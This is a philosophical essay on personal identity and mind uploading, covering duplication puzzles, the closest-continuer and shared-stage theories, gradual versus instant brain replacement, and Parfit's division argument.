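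1. Suppose that you could exist only if one detailed type occurred, such as a particular set of genes or memories.
2. Nature produces only a minute fraction of the types that are possible.
3. From your point of view, it would then be an enormous coincidence that yours was one of them.
4. If any conscious being would have been you, there is no coincidence, because you would exist whichever types occurred.
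5. You do exist, so it is far more likely that any conscious being would have been you.

Zuboff compares this to finding a thousand coins on the floor, all showing heads. If one person says the coins were fair and another says they all had two heads, you should believe the second. On the ordinary view, you exist only because one particular sperm out of about 200 million fertilized the egg, and the same was true of each of your ancestors. According to *a brief proof that you are every conscious thing*, a later version of the argument on the forum LessWrong, the required sperm succeeding thirty-seven times is already less likely than a thousand fair coins all landing heads. Zuboff concludes that there is only one person, who has every experience, and that we seem to be separate only because our brains are not connected.

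One reader on the forum objected that every shuffled pack of cards is in a very unlikely order, yet nobody concludes that someone rigged it. A defender of the argument answered that an order is surprising if it matches another one fixed in advance. For example, a sleeper might be due to wake only if a thousand coin tosses match a list already assigned to them. If they wake, they should suspect that the tosses didn't matter.

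Another reader pointed out that the same people are born whether or not they are all secretly one person. Joe, for instance, would exist in either case, so he learns nothing from finding that he exists. The defender replied that this takes Joe's existence for granted, when his existence is the surprising thing. A third comment traced the disagreement to the self-indication assumption, which the argument seems to need. On this disputed principle, you should reason as if you had been picked at random from all the people who might have existed, not only from those who do.

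A simpler reason to doubt the comparison with the sleeper is that the sleeper is already in bed, with a list, before anyone tosses a coin, and so can be lucky or unlucky. Before your parents met, nobody was waiting with your genes on a list. Someone was going to be born, and whoever it was could have marvelled at the odds.

The argument also applies to animalists who think that you began as one particular embryo, since they face the same odds. And a patternist who relies on a chain of causes needn't say that you could have existed only with your present memories. If your family had moved to Lisbon when you were two, you would have grown up with different memories and another language, but you would still have been you. A copy only has to meet the requirements for you to continue existing, which are a separate matter from what it took for you to begin.

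If Zuboff were right, every copy would be you, however much the machine lost, and so would your neighbour, who was never copied. A woman who wanted to go on remembering her children would still need to know whether the machine had recorded her memories of them.

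## If the pattern is copied twice, which copy is the person?

A machine that recorded every feature of a person could use the same record twice. Suppose the teletransporter destroys the traveller's body on Earth as usual but sends its signal to two receivers, one on Mars and one on the Moon. Two men wake up with the traveller's memories and the cut on his lip. If a person survives whenever their pattern continues, each of these men is the traveller. Call the traveller *x*, the man on Mars *y* and the man on the Moon *z*:

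1. *y* has the traveller's pattern, so *x* = *y*.
2. *z* has it too, and got it in the same way, so *x* = *z*.
3. If *x* = *y* and *x* = *z*, then *y* = *z*.
4. But *y* is on Mars and *z* is on the Moon, and one can be asleep while the other is awake, so *y* and *z* are two people.

The last two steps contradict each other. The contradiction comes from saying that each man is numerically identical with the traveller, not just exactly like him.

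### Guy Fawkes twice over

The argument goes back to Bernard Williams, who also invented the puzzle about the man with Guy Fawkes's memories. In *Problems of the Self* (1973), Williams calls the man Charles and supposes that his brother Robert changes in the same way. They can't both be Fawkes, because Fawkes would then be in two places at once and the brothers would be one man. We could say that Charles is Fawkes and Robert is only like him, but we would have no more reason to say that than the reverse. Williams concludes that both have merely become like Fawkes. Charles is in the same condition whether or not Robert changes, so the best thing to say if Charles changes alone is also that he has become like Fawkes.

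Requiring the memories to have the right cause would exclude both brothers, but it wouldn't decide between the men on Mars and the Moon, who both got their memories from the traveller in the same way.

Williams concludes from the case that a test for identity can't be something that two later people could both pass, because identity is a one-one relation. Any number of people could have Fawkes's character and apparent memories, so these can't be the test. Williams thinks that a person's body has to continue as well.

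One objection is that a body could in principle split in two, as an amoeba does. Williams answers that anyone who traced the body's path carefully would discover the split, just as we trace a billiard ball's path to check whether it is the one that started the game. Examining Charles's memories, however thoroughly, would never reveal that Robert exists. A patternist could try to give a similar answer, since tracing the signal from Earth would lead to both receivers. But the cases still differ, because splitting happens to the amoeba itself, whereas the man on Mars would have exactly the same history if the receiver on the Moon had been switched off.

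### A man wakes up in the scanner

Susan Schneider, in Nautilus, takes her version of the problem from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, whose hero, Jake Sullivan, has an inoperable brain tumour that could kill him at any moment. A company called Immortex offers to copy the organisation of his brain into an android, which will take over his property and legal identity. The original Jake will live out his days in a comfortable colony on the Moon. Jake gets into the scanner looking forward to his new life. When a doctor tells him he can come out, he feels his chest rise and fall and realises he is still the one with the tumour.

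Both Jake and the android feel continuous with the man who got into the scanner, but Schneider argues that they are no more the same person than identical twins are. So having Jake's pattern can't be enough to make someone Jake. She suggests that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time, as you do when you go out to get the mail. The man who walked from the scanner to the spaceship followed such a path, so he is Jake, and the android is "an unwitting impostor".

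Jake's shock isn't good evidence, because if Sawyer had told the scene from the android's side, it would have begun with relief that the scan had worked. The requirement of a continuous path is a better argument, but it depends on what counts as a path. A radio signal also moves continuously through space, and Moravec says his pattern would move continuously through the beam. The requirement excludes the android only if the path must be that of a body or brain, not just of information.

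That is a large concession for a patternist, because it rules out every journey by scanner, even with a single receiver. Schneider points out that few people would have paid Immortex if its salesman had admitted this. Coseru (2024), in *Artificial Minds and the Dilemma of Personal Identity*, agrees that sameness of pattern isn't enough, and suggests thinking of living things as processes, for which change is normal. On this view too, the man in the scanner would presumably be Jake, since the process in his body never stopped.

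### One procedure, two customers

Olson raises a related problem that arises even with only one copy. The Rosetta Stone differs from a perfect replica, even if nobody can tell them apart, because the Stone is more than two thousand years old and the replica is new. A person should differ from a replica of that person in the same way.

Suppose that two societies have a scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain, made shortly before he died in 1951. The British Wittgenstein Society has a long list of questions about his work, but it fears that answering them would be traumatic for him, so it wants a replica to do it. The Austrian society wants the man himself, to attract foreign visitors. If uploading can bring a person back, both projects should be possible. But both societies would have to load the scan into a computer and run it in exactly the same way. Olson concludes that, on this view, there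 would be no difference between bringing Wittgenstein back and making somebody new who is just like him.

A patternist may say that there is no difference, and that the British society is mistaken about what it has ordered. This is consistent, but it means that nobody could ever make a replica of a person.

Olson thinks the problem of two copies and the problem of the two societies both come from a deeper one. Neither is specific to computers, since both arise for teleportation as well as uploading. The deeper problem, which also underlies his objection to travel by telegraph, is that we are material things and a signal moves none of our matter. If he is right, the traveller wouldn't arrive even if there were only one receiver.

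If Olson is right about what we are, this explains why neither society could get Wittgenstein back, but it doesn't explain every case of branching. When an amoeba divides, both halves keep some of its matter, and we still can't say that each half is the original amoeba. So even someone who thinks people are material things needs an answer to the argument about *x*, *y* and *z*.

### One message in many books

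A single case makes the replies easier to compare. *Personal Identity and Uploading* (Walker, 2011) quotes Parfit's sequel to his teletransporter story. After many successful trips, the traveller presses the green button and hears a whirring sound, but stays conscious. He leaves the cubicle and complains that the machine isn't working. The attendant hands him a card explaining that the new scanner records people without destroying them. Meanwhile, his copy has woken up on Mars.

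Suppose the man on Earth lives one more year and then dies in a car accident, while the man on Mars lives another forty. Did the traveller die in the accident?

Moravec would say that there was only one person when the copy woke up. He considers a transmitter with two receivers and says that both copies are you, just as "I am not jelly" is one message however many books contain it. It becomes a different message only if someone changes the words significantly, for example to "I am not peanut butter". The original message survives until every written copy is gone and nobody remembers enough to reconstruct it.

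Moravec concedes that people differ from messages because they are also processes. The two copies begin to diverge as soon as they live separate lives. If someone kills one immediately, the person survives in the other, and everything that person might have done is still possible. But someone who kills one after both have lived for a year has murdered "a unique human being". So the car accident kills somebody, though most of what the traveller was on the day of the scan continues on Mars. Moravec doesn't say how far two copies have to diverge before they are two people, and compares the question to asking when a fetus becomes a person.

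Divergence is a poor way to count people, though its vague boundary isn't a serious objection. If 2% of a person's features change each year, as in the calculation about gradual change, then after a year each of the two men would still have 98% of the traveller's features, and they would share about 96% with each other (0.98 × 0.98). Anyone shares about the same percentage with themselves two years earlier. If a 4% difference is enough to make the men two people, it should also be enough to make you a different person every two years.

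Moravec could answer that they are two people because they live separately in two bodies. But they already have two bodies when the second man wakes up. And if separate bodies and lives make them different people, then sharing a pattern is not enough to make them the same person.

### A rule against branching

The most common reply, which is built into Parfit's criterion, adds a uniqueness condition, so that a later person is you if they are the only person psychologically continuous with you at that time. The traveller therefore reaches Mars if there is one receiver, but if there are two, neither man is the traveller, which avoids the contradiction.

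Olson calls it arbitrary to say that you survive only if the pattern is copied just once. If one transfer is enough to keep you alive, it is hard to see how a second transfer, which has no effect on the first, could end your existence. The only explanation seems to be that you would otherwise be identical with two different people, which is a contradiction. That is a reason to describe the case differently, but it doesn't explain what happened to you.

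The rule gives an even stranger result when the scan leaves the original alive. Two people are then continuous with the traveller, so neither of them is him. The traveller ceased to exist in the cubicle, and the man who walked out is someone new. When the accident kills that man a year later, he has existed for only a year, though he believes he is older. Olson adds that, for all he knows, Martians could be scanning his brain and making a copy right now. If so, he might cease to exist in the middle of a sentence, and someone with false memories would finish it.

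Most people would want to amend the rule so that the traveller stays with his body if his body survives. Under the amended rule, the body settles which of two candidates is the traveller, but it doesn't matter when there is only one. A patternist who thinks people can survive without their old bodies has no obvious reason to favour the candidate who still has his.

Williams also points out that if the test is whether you are now the only person with the right resemblance to someone in the past, you could pass it by getting rid of your rival. In the case of the accident, the man on Mars would become the traveller when a car killed his rival on Earth, though nothing happened on Mars. The rule can avoid this by counting everyone who is ever continuous with the traveller, including the dead. But then making another copy in a thousand years could change who a person is today.

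Some facts do depend on what happens elsewhere, such as whether a runner has won a race. But winning is a comparison with other runners, and whether someone is still alive doesn't seem to be a comparison. Parfit keeps the rule but holds that identity isn't what matters in survival, so the rule matters less.

### The closest continuer

In 1981, Robert Nozick proposed a rule for comparing the copies. The blog post *closest continuer, closest predecessor and the quandary of overlap situations* (2010) quotes it: "To be something later is to be its closest continuer." A continuer resembles the earlier thing and owes its features to it. If several people continue you, the closest one is you, as long as that person is close enough. If two tie for closest, neither of them is you.

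Nozick's view handles the surviving original better than a simple rule against branching does. The man on Earth has the traveller's body as well as his psychology, so he is the closest continuer, and he dies in the accident. The man on Mars is somebody new. But if the scanner had destroyed the body on Earth, the man on Mars would have been the closest continuer and therefore the traveller. The view can therefore explain why people expect the old machine to take them to Mars and the new one to leave them on Earth.

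The drawback of Nozick's theory is that who the man on Mars is depends on what happened to someone else on another planet. Slors (2004), in *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, accepts this and calls the theory externalist. Slors reads it as an attempt to solve a problem that can't be solved by looking only at how the earlier and later person are related. That may be true, since the relation between the traveller and the man on Mars is the same with either machine. But the fact that the relation is the same could also be a reason to give the same answer for both machines, as Williams does.

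The rule also doesn't include a measure of how close a continuer is. Nozick thought that people have to supply their own, so the rule helps to organise the question but doesn't answer it. Someone who cares only about psychology might say that the two men were equally close on the day of the scan, in which case the traveller no longer existed. If closeness depends on the whole future, the year of overlap matters too. The man on Mars will live forty times as long as the man on Earth, and may carry out many more of the traveller's plans. It would be odd if this made him the traveller, but the rule alone doesn't exclude it.

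### Two people in one cubicle

David Lewis avoids the contradiction by denying that there was only one traveller. In *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* (1983), he holds that two people can share some of their temporal parts, or stages. Olson compares them to railway lines that share a track for part of the way and then diverge. On this view, two people got into the cubicle. One lived on Earth until the accident, and the other continued on Mars. The argument about *x*, *y* and *z* would therefore fail because *x* does not name one person.

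As *All the World's a Stage* explains, this view is meant to reconcile the belief that identity matters in survival with the belief that psychological continuity does. It holds that stages belong to one person exactly when they are psychologically continuous. The notes *Survival and Identity* show how to soften the strange result that two people were in the cubicle before the scan. If we count people who share their present stage as one, there is one person in the cubicle before the scan and two afterwards.

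Even when softened, the view makes the number of people in the cubicle depend on what happens later. If the receiver on Mars had broken down, only one person would ever have been there. If someone might copy you next week, you can't know today how many people are sitting in your chair.

Parfit objects that sharing stages doesn't give both people what they want. Suppose the traveller knows about the copy and hopes to survive for many years. One of the people in the cubicle will, and the other has a year left. Lewis replies that they can't have separate hopes, because they share every thought. Even "let me survive" fails, since "me" doesn't pick out either of them. The nearest they can come is a plural hope, which might be "let at least one of us survive" or "let all of us survive". Lewis thinks the first, weaker hope is the one that matters. The person who goes to Mars clearly gets what matters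 in survival, and he couldn't have had the stronger hope without sharing it.

To test this, Lewis borrows an example from Justin Leiber's novel *Beyond Rejection*, a kind of insurance in which a company records your mind from time to time. If you die in an accident, the company plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Lewis says that anyone who finds this satisfactory mainly has the weaker hope.

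The reply works only for the time before the scan. Afterwards, the man on Earth has thoughts that he shares with nobody. When he sees the car coming, he can hope that he himself will survive, but he doesn't. He dies on Lewis's theory too, though the theory implies that he couldn't have worried about this in the right way a year earlier.

### One person who branches

Other philosophers accept that one person can become two. *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* defends this view for a scan that leaves the original awake. It argues that the original's stream of consciousness branches, and that the person continues in both the old body and the upload. People usually say instead that the stream carries on in the old body and the upload starts a new one. If the paper is right, the traveller in the case of the accident survives on Earth for a year and on Mars for forty,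 and the accident ends one of his branches.

When a river divides around an island, we can easily think of both channels as continuing it, without choosing one as the real river. But the two channels are not identical with each other, so continuing the river can't be the same as being identical with it. If the same is true of people, survival doesn't require numerical identity, and the contradiction disappears. A patternist who accepts this has to give up the claim that the man on Mars *is* the traveller.

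The branching view is also hard to apply to one's own future. Gäb (2023) argues in *Should You Upload Your Mind?* that the question seems to have a definite answer from the inside. Either my experience will continue after the scan, as it does when I fall asleep and wake up, or it won't. Someone about to press the button may want to know whether he will next see the attendant or Mars. A defender of branching has to say that he will see both, though nobody will see both at once. Gäb admits that we don't know what makes an experience mine. The feeling that there must be one answer may therefore be mistaken, but it is hard to give up.

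Walker uses the distinction between types and tokens to argue that a person can survive branching. The usual objection is that survival requires numerical identity, and several replicas are not identical with one another, so they can't all preserve the original person. Walker applies the same reasoning to *Hamlet*. Our copies are different tokens, and Shakespeare's manuscript is lost, but the play survives because the copies are all tokens of one type. So the objection fails for plays, and Walker thinks it fails for people too.

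Suppose a machine destroyed Mark Walker and made a thousand replicas of him. Walker points out that choosing the real one by lottery would be no more convincing than numbering every copy of *Hamlet* and drawing the real one from a hat.

When the scan leaves the original alive, Walker says the man on Earth is the same token and the same type as the traveller, while the man on Mars is only the same type. This explains why the man on Earth seems to have the better claim to be the traveller. It also means the accident destroys the token but leaves the type. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* uses the same distinction to allow for branching, and rejects Lewis's idea that there were two people all along.

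None of this is contradictory, but someone who believes in body identity can accept nearly all of it. They agree that the traveller's body stays on Earth and that a man of the same type lives on Mars, and add only that the traveller is the token. The comparison with *Hamlet* doesn't refute them, because everyone already agrees that a play is not its original manuscript.

### Why nobody asks which performance is the symphony

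Suppose orchestras in Vienna and Boston play Brahms's Fourth Symphony on the same evening. We don't ask which performance is the symphony, because neither is identical with it. Each is a performance *of* the symphony, and one symphony can have many performances. If we call the symphony *x* and the performances *y* and *z*, the first two steps of the argument are false, so the contradiction doesn't follow. The work played in Vienna is identical with the work played in Boston, but this doesn't produce a contradiction, because there is only one work.

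A patternist can avoid the problem in the same way, by saying that the traveller is related to the men on Earth and Mars as a symphony is to its performances. Olson agrees that this would solve both of the problems he raises. The two men would be the same person in the way that two volumes can be the same book, and both societies would get the original Wittgenstein.

If the person is the pattern itself, then neither man is a person. Each is an instance of one, and the person is something abstract, which makes it hard to explain how a person could think or feel. The man who saw the car coming was frightened, but the patternist has to say that he was not, strictly speaking, a person who was about to die, and that nobody died in the accident because the traveller still had an instance on Mars.

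We would also have to count people differently. Williams imagines a machine that can print off several people from one set of stored information. A room with two Smiths and three Robinsons would contain five people if we counted copies and two if we counted types. If you loved Mary Smith as a type, you might visit a run-down Mary Smith who lived nearby, just as an opera lover might go to a poor provincial performance of *Figaro* rather than hear none. Williams thinks that much of what we call loving a person would begin to break down. Different experiences would make the copies less alike, and someone who loved one of them might love her in spite of her being a Mary Smith.

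The law might have practical reasons to count types. Walker imagines that McCoy kills Hatfield and then steps into a machine that destroys him and builds a replica. If the law treats the replica as a new person, it can't hold him responsible for a murder committed before he existed, and other murderers could escape punishment the same way. This gives a court good reason to punish the replica, but it is weak evidence that he is McCoy. If the machine left the original alive, a court that counted types would presumably have to imprison both men for one murder.

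The comparison also becomes less useful as the two men change. Playing a symphony doesn't alter it, but after forty years, the man on Mars and the man who stayed on Earth might have different beliefs, families and languages. A folk song can diverge like this in two villages, and people can call the results one song or two without difficulty. To treat the men the same way, the patternist has to define the pattern loosely enough to include both lives. A stricter definition would make them two people at some point, and the patternist would again have to say which of them, if either, was the traveller.

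A patternist could instead say that people are like performances. The man hit by the car and the man on Mars would then each be a person. But it is unclear whether a performance can move to another city, as in the case of the pianist who phones a colleague in Tokyo, so it would be just as unclear whether the traveller had reached Mars.

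## Is gradual replacement different from scanning and copying?

Some people who would refuse to be scanned and copied are less worried about having their brain replaced a little at a time, because there never seems to be a second person who could claim to be the first. Moravec describes an operation of this kind. While the patient is awake, a robot surgeon numbs and opens the skull, examines a clump of about 100 neurons near the surface, and writes a program that models what they do. It runs the program on a nearby computer with the same inputs as the clump. Tiny relays then let the patient switch between the neurons and the program by pressing a button. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the clump and starts on the next one.

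When the last clump is gone, the whole mind is running on the computer, though the patient has never lost consciousness or even a train of thought. The surgeon then disconnects the old body and installs the computer in a new one.

Moravec also describes a quicker option, in which a machine scans the whole brain at once and builds a new person from the scan. He expects some people to object that this only makes a copy, and he calls that objection an understandable misconception. A patternist should agree with him, since gradual replacement and scanning both end with the same pattern in the same kind of machine.

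### Two arguments about Dave

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, tries to argue from the slow procedure to the quick one in small steps. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain every month with silicon circuits that work exactly as the old tissue did. It is natural to think that Dave survives each month. After 100 months his brain is entirely silicon. If he survived each month, he survived the whole process, because identity is transitive.

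The surgeons could also work faster. Chalmers finds it hard to see why hours should differ in principle from years, or seconds from minutes. At the limit, the surgeons replace the whole brain at once. So he argues:

1. Dave survives gradual uploading.
2. If Dave survives gradual uploading, he survives instant uploading.
3. So Dave survives instant uploading.

Both procedures destroy the original brain. Chalmers's opposing argument starts from a scan that leaves the original unharmed, so that there are two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave will naturally think that Dave's friends and possessions are his, and that DigiDave is at best a copy. The argument continues:

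1. If the original brain survives the scan, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in that case, he is not Dave when the scan destroys the original brain either.
3. So DigiDave is not Dave when the scan destroys the original brain.

These arguments can't both be sound. Chalmers thinks the best reply to the pessimistic one is that Dave continues as both BioDave and DigiDave, in Parfit's sense of survival without identity. He thinks the best reply to the optimistic one is that the stages between the old brain and the new one are essential. His instincts favour optimism, but he would hesitate before an instant destructive upload. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that Chalmers cites, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that a traveller survives teletransportation, and 31% that the traveller dies.

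### Does Dave survive the 100 months?

If the slow procedure kills Dave, he dies either in a particular month or by degrees. If one month's work kills him, the surgeons could divide that work into smaller and smaller steps, and eventually the loss of a single neuron would have to be fatal. But we lose single neurons in ordinary life, apparently without dying. To the suggestion that Dave dies by degrees, Chalmers responds by asking whether the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains is also killing us by degrees.

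The comparison with metabolism is weaker than it looks, because metabolism replaces molecules inside neurons that mostly last a lifetime, whereas Dave's surgeons remove the neurons themselves. Someone who thinks a person is a living brain can say that metabolism maintains the brain while the surgeons are getting rid of it.

Conscious Entities' *Downloading Hauskeller* describes an objection by the philosopher Michael Hauskeller. Someone could alter a picture of one man a tiny bit at a time until it was a picture of another. Nobody could say when it changed, but the two men would still be different people. So small steps can add up to a large difference. But the picture's appearance changes, and appearance is what matters in a portrait. Dave still thinks and behaves at the end just as he would have anyway. The only difference that has built up over the 100 months is the silicon, and people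 disagree about whether that matters.

Chalmers also argues more directly that Dave survives. If Dave is awake throughout, replacing a few neurons at a time shouldn't interrupt his consciousness. There would then be a single stream of consciousness from beginning to end, which Chalmers considers an extremely strong reason to say that the same person is there. The argument assumes that silicon can carry experience. It also gives no reason to think that a person dies when the stream stops, and patients who recover after surgeons cool their brains until electrical activity stops suggest otherwise. The argument therefore supports the slow procedure but doesn't count against the quick one.

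Chalmers predicts that once people have seen friends and relatives go through gradual uploading, the belief that the process kills people will come to seem faintly ridiculous. He is probably right about what people would believe, but the uploads would say the same things whether or not the original people had survived.

### Repairing one thing or building another

The philosophers Joe Corabi and Susan Schneider think going slowly doesn't help. As Goldwater reports, they argue that however long the process takes, there must be a "dramatic moment" when the computer assembles the data and the new system begins to exist. Chalmers replies that they have the wrong procedure in mind. If surgeons replace neurons one at a time, the brain goes from wholly biological to 99% biological, then 98%, and no new system suddenly begins to exist.

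The reply works for Dave and for Moravec's patient because each new part starts up inside a system that is already running. It would fail if the surgeon removed the clumps over several years, stored the programs, and started them all together at the end. The reply therefore depends on the old and new parts working together, which a slow procedure doesn't guarantee.

Goldwater thinks Corabi and Schneider's mistake is natural, because uploading normally means sending data to a separate machine, which Dave's surgeons don't do. Goldwater compares their work to "gradual faxing", or replacing a single sheet of paper bit by bit. The sheet ends up with new parts, but nobody has received a fax. Similarly, Dave ends up as a cyborg, and a cyborg, like a brain, can't be sent by radio. Even if he could survive having his parts replaced at any speed, it wouldn't follow that he could survive transmission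 to another machine. Goldwater concludes that we have no reason to accept Chalmers's step from gradual to instant uploading.

Weber replies in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* that whether gradual replacement counts as uploading is only a verbal question. Weber is right about the word "uploading", but the difference between repairing a thing and building another one is more than verbal.

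Goldwater's distinction is harder to apply to Moravec's surgeon, because the surgeon's programs run on a computer beside the bed, so information does leave the skull. If a computer wired into a brain becomes part of it, the surgeon is replacing parts of one thing. Otherwise, the surgeon is sending information to another. It isn't obvious whether the computer becomes part of the brain, just as it isn't obvious whether a machine that pumps a patient's blood during heart surgery is briefly part of the patient.

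The objection also leaves a gap between the two procedures. Surgeons could in principle replace Dave's whole brain instantly inside his skull, without moving him anywhere.

### A case in the middle

*The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (Wiley and Koene, 2016) uses a case of instant replacement to connect gradual replacement with scanning and copying. Billions of artificial neurons enter the brain, and each one finds a biological neuron and learns to do what it does. Then someone flips a master switch, and all the artificial neurons take over at once. Wiley and Koene assume that the technology works perfectly, and that slow replacement, instant replacement and scanning all produce the same artificial brain, atom for atom.

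Wiley and Koene first compare instant replacement with scanning. The obvious difference is distance, since a scan can produce the new brain across the room or across the universe. But an artificial neuron can't occupy the same place as the biological one, so even inside the skull each neuron's function moves by about 10 to 100 microns. If people can survive a move of microns but not of metres, there must be an exact distance beyond which they die, or a range of distances at which the new brain contains, for example, 30% of the old person and 70% of a new one. They find both ideas indefensible, because the brains would be identical in every case.

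They add that the tiny jumps of all the neurons come to hundreds or even thousands of kilometres. This total doesn't strengthen the argument, because nothing travels that far. If a million people each take a one-metre step to the left, their steps add up to 1,000 kilometres, but no one has moved more than a metre. Still, it is hard to believe that anyone's life could depend on a few centimetres.

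The other comparison is between instant and slow replacement, which differ in speed. Even slow replacement would have to be quite fast. Replacing one of Moravec's clumps every second, day and night, would take about 27 years. Wiley and Koene calculate that surgeons would have to replace 10,000 neurons a second to finish in 100 days, and a million a second to finish in one day. If people can survive slow replacement but not the master switch, there must again be either a fatal speed or a range of speeds that produce mixtures of two people. No measurement of the finished brain could reveal either, so Wiley and Koene think the simpler theory is that speed makes no difference.

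This resembles the old puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing any single grain seems not to matter, but the heap eventually disappears. Wiley and Koene answer that everyone agrees a heap differs from a single grain, but people dispute whether slow replacement differs from scanning at all.

Much of their case rests on the finished brains being exactly alike. But things that are exactly alike can have different histories, like Olson's Rosetta Stone and its replica, which no one could tell apart by measurement either.

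### Where a defender of continuity would resist

Weber accepts for the sake of argument that distance doesn't matter, but resists Wiley and Koene's claim that speed never matters. A tree can replace its cells over many years and still be the same tree. If something destroyed and replaced all its cells in an instant, most people would say it was a new tree. Wiley and Koene's claim implies that those people are wrong.

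Weber treats the speed of replacement as only a sign of immanent causation, the process by which a lasting thing helps to cause its own later states. New parts can join in this process once the old parts have absorbed them. In Weber's simple model, an object has 100 parts, and a new part counts as old after three units of time. If one part changes per unit, 97 of the 100 parts at work are old. That number falls to 85 at five parts per unit, 70 at ten, and zero if all the parts change at once.

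The three-unit rule is only an illustration, but a brain may have a natural timescale. A neuron takes about a thousandth of a second to fire. If surgeons take a day to replace a brain, most of the new neurons will exchange signals with old ones many times before the last old one is removed. If a switch replaces them all in a millionth of a second, no new neuron exchanges signals with an old one. This difference does not depend on whether we notice it, although Wiley and Koene suspect that we call a jump safe merely because it is too small for us to notice.

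It also shows how Chalmers's series of faster and faster operations could fail at the last step. However fast you run across a bridge, at some moment you are in the middle, so someone who appears on the far side without having been in the middle has not run across it.

Some speeds would still be borderline. Weber accepts this and thinks there may be no fact about whether someone survives at those speeds, even though we can't imagine such a case from the inside. This result is uncomfortable, but there are also borderline speeds for trees.

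A patternist's better objection is that the artificial neurons learned their functions from the biological ones, so the old brain did cause the new brain to be as it is. Weber doesn't count this because Weber requires the causation to happen within one object, but whether one person continues through the change is what the two sides disagree about. Weber also assumes that people survive only as long as their "mental hardware" does, which a patternist denies. The argument therefore shows that it is reasonable to accept slow replacement and refuse the scanner, which is all that Weber claims, but it gives a committed patternist little reason to do so.

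Two other cases suggest that gradual replacement has fewer advantages than it seems to. Moravec describes a method in which surgeons cut the bundle of fibres joining the brain's hemispheres and connect the ends through a computer. The computer passes messages between the hemispheres, learns to think as they do, and begins to insert messages of its own. As the brain fades with age, the computer takes over. Even after years of working with the brain, it might never have learned some of the person's memories. Similarly, a husband and wife can spend forty years learning to finish each other's sentences, but nobody thinks that the widow is her husband after he dies.

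In the other case, there is again a second claimant. Wiley and Koene point out that replacement in place needn't destroy the original brain. Suppose the robot surgeon keeps every clump alive and later reassembles them. One person would then be in the computer, after an unbroken stream of consciousness, and another would have all the original neurons. Anyone who thinks continuity determines which of them is the original person would have to say which kind of continuity counts.

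### The argument in reverse

Kurzweil starts with scanning and reaches a much gloomier conclusion, that gradual replacement would be the end of him. He imagines someone telling him one morning that he now exists in a more durable form, so nobody needs his old body and brain. He says he might "beg to differ", because a copy wouldn't be him. He reasons that gradual replacement also leaves a new Ray and no old one.

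Chalmers and Kurzweil both connect gradual replacement to scanning and copying, but they argue in opposite directions. Anyone sure that Dave survives the 100 months of replacement has a reason to think he would survive scanning too, while anyone sure that scanning kills has a reason to think the robot surgeon does as well. Wiley and Koene's argument also works in both directions. They favour survival, but say their reasoning proves only that either both procedures preserve the person or neither does.

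Kurzweil notices that gradual replacement never produces an old and a new version of him at the same time, but he treats it as equivalent to scanning and copying because both end in the same way. This leads him to doubt that he survives even ordinary metabolism. That doubt is a good reason for him to question either the equivalence or his certainty that the scanner would kill him.

### What the answer decides

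How the procedures compare depends on what a person needs in order to survive. The table assumes that artificial neurons can carry experience and that the rest of the body stays alive in both kinds of replacement.

| What survival requires | Slow replacement | Instant replacement in the skull | Scanning and copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pattern, in any material | Survives | Survives | Survives |
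| A brain that changes only bit by bit | Survives | Dies | Dies |
| The same living animal, with or without its original brain | Survives | Survives | Dies |
| The original living neurons | Dies | Dies | Dies |

The third row is the view of many animalists. As Weber notes, they don't think the brain is essential to the organism, so they can accept that a person survives having their brain replaced. On their view, Moravec's patient would survive all the brain surgery and then die when the surgeon disconnected the old body.

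A perfect scan and a perfect gradual replacement preserve the same pattern. Anyone who thinks the replacement would save Dave but the scan would kill him therefore believes that something besides the pattern matters, and is not a patternist. A patternist can prefer the robot surgeon only for practical reasons, such as the chance to press the button and catch a mistake early.

Someone unsure which row is correct has a different reason to choose the slow procedure, because it does at least as well as the others in every row. Chalmers calls gradual uploading the safest kind and says he would be happy to go through it. He can consistently choose it without deciding whether the scanner would kill him.

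## Is a copy as good as the original?

Someone could believe the scanner would kill them and still press the green button, if they thought the person on Mars would be just as good. Whether a copy is as good as the original is a question about value, and the answer partly depends on who is asking. The traveller's employer may only need someone who can do his job. His wife probably wants more, and the traveller wants to know whether to look forward to life on Mars or dread pressing the button.

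Moravec holds that, for everyone, "a faithful copy is exactly as good as the original." He infers this from pattern identity, which implies that the copy is the person. Parfit reaches nearly the same conclusion without assuming that the copy is the person, so his argument might persuade people who reject pattern identity.

### What should the traveller care about?

In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit asks what matters in survival, by which he means what gives us a special reason to care about our own future, rather than what makes survival good. Someone who faces years of pain may have nothing to look forward to, but still has a special reason to worry about that pain that they don't have to worry about a stranger's. Parfit imagines a man who would accept severe pain on any other day to avoid mild pain on a future Tuesday. This is irrational, because a pain is no worse for coming on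 a Tuesday. But most people think they have an excellent reason to care more about a pain if it will be their own.

Parfit disagrees. He thinks that relation R, his name for psychological connectedness and continuity, is what mostly matters, whatever its cause. The man on Mars has relation R to the traveller, so Parfit thinks the traveller should regard the journey as about as good as ordinary survival, whether or not the man on Mars is him.

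### The argument from division

Parfit's main argument uses a case he calls My Division. He imagines that he is one of three identical triplets. His body is fatally injured, as are his brothers' brains, so surgeons put half of his brain into each brother's body. He assumes that either half could support his whole mental life, and admits that this may be false and that nobody may ever be able to divide the lower brain. The argument runs roughly like this:

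1. Parfit would survive if surgeons moved his whole brain into a brother's body.
2. People have survived the loss of half their brain, so he would also survive if surgeons moved one half and destroyed the other.
3. If surgeons successfully move both halves, each of the two people who wake up is related to him just as the one survivor would have been.
4. He can't be both of them, and nothing makes him one rather than the other, so the best description is that he is neither.
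5. But his relation to each of them lacks nothing that it would have had if the other half had been destroyed.
6. So that relation contains what matters in survival, although it isn't identity.

Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" He compares thinking of division as death to thinking that a drug that would double your remaining years would kill you. The only difference is that with division, the extra years happen at the same time.

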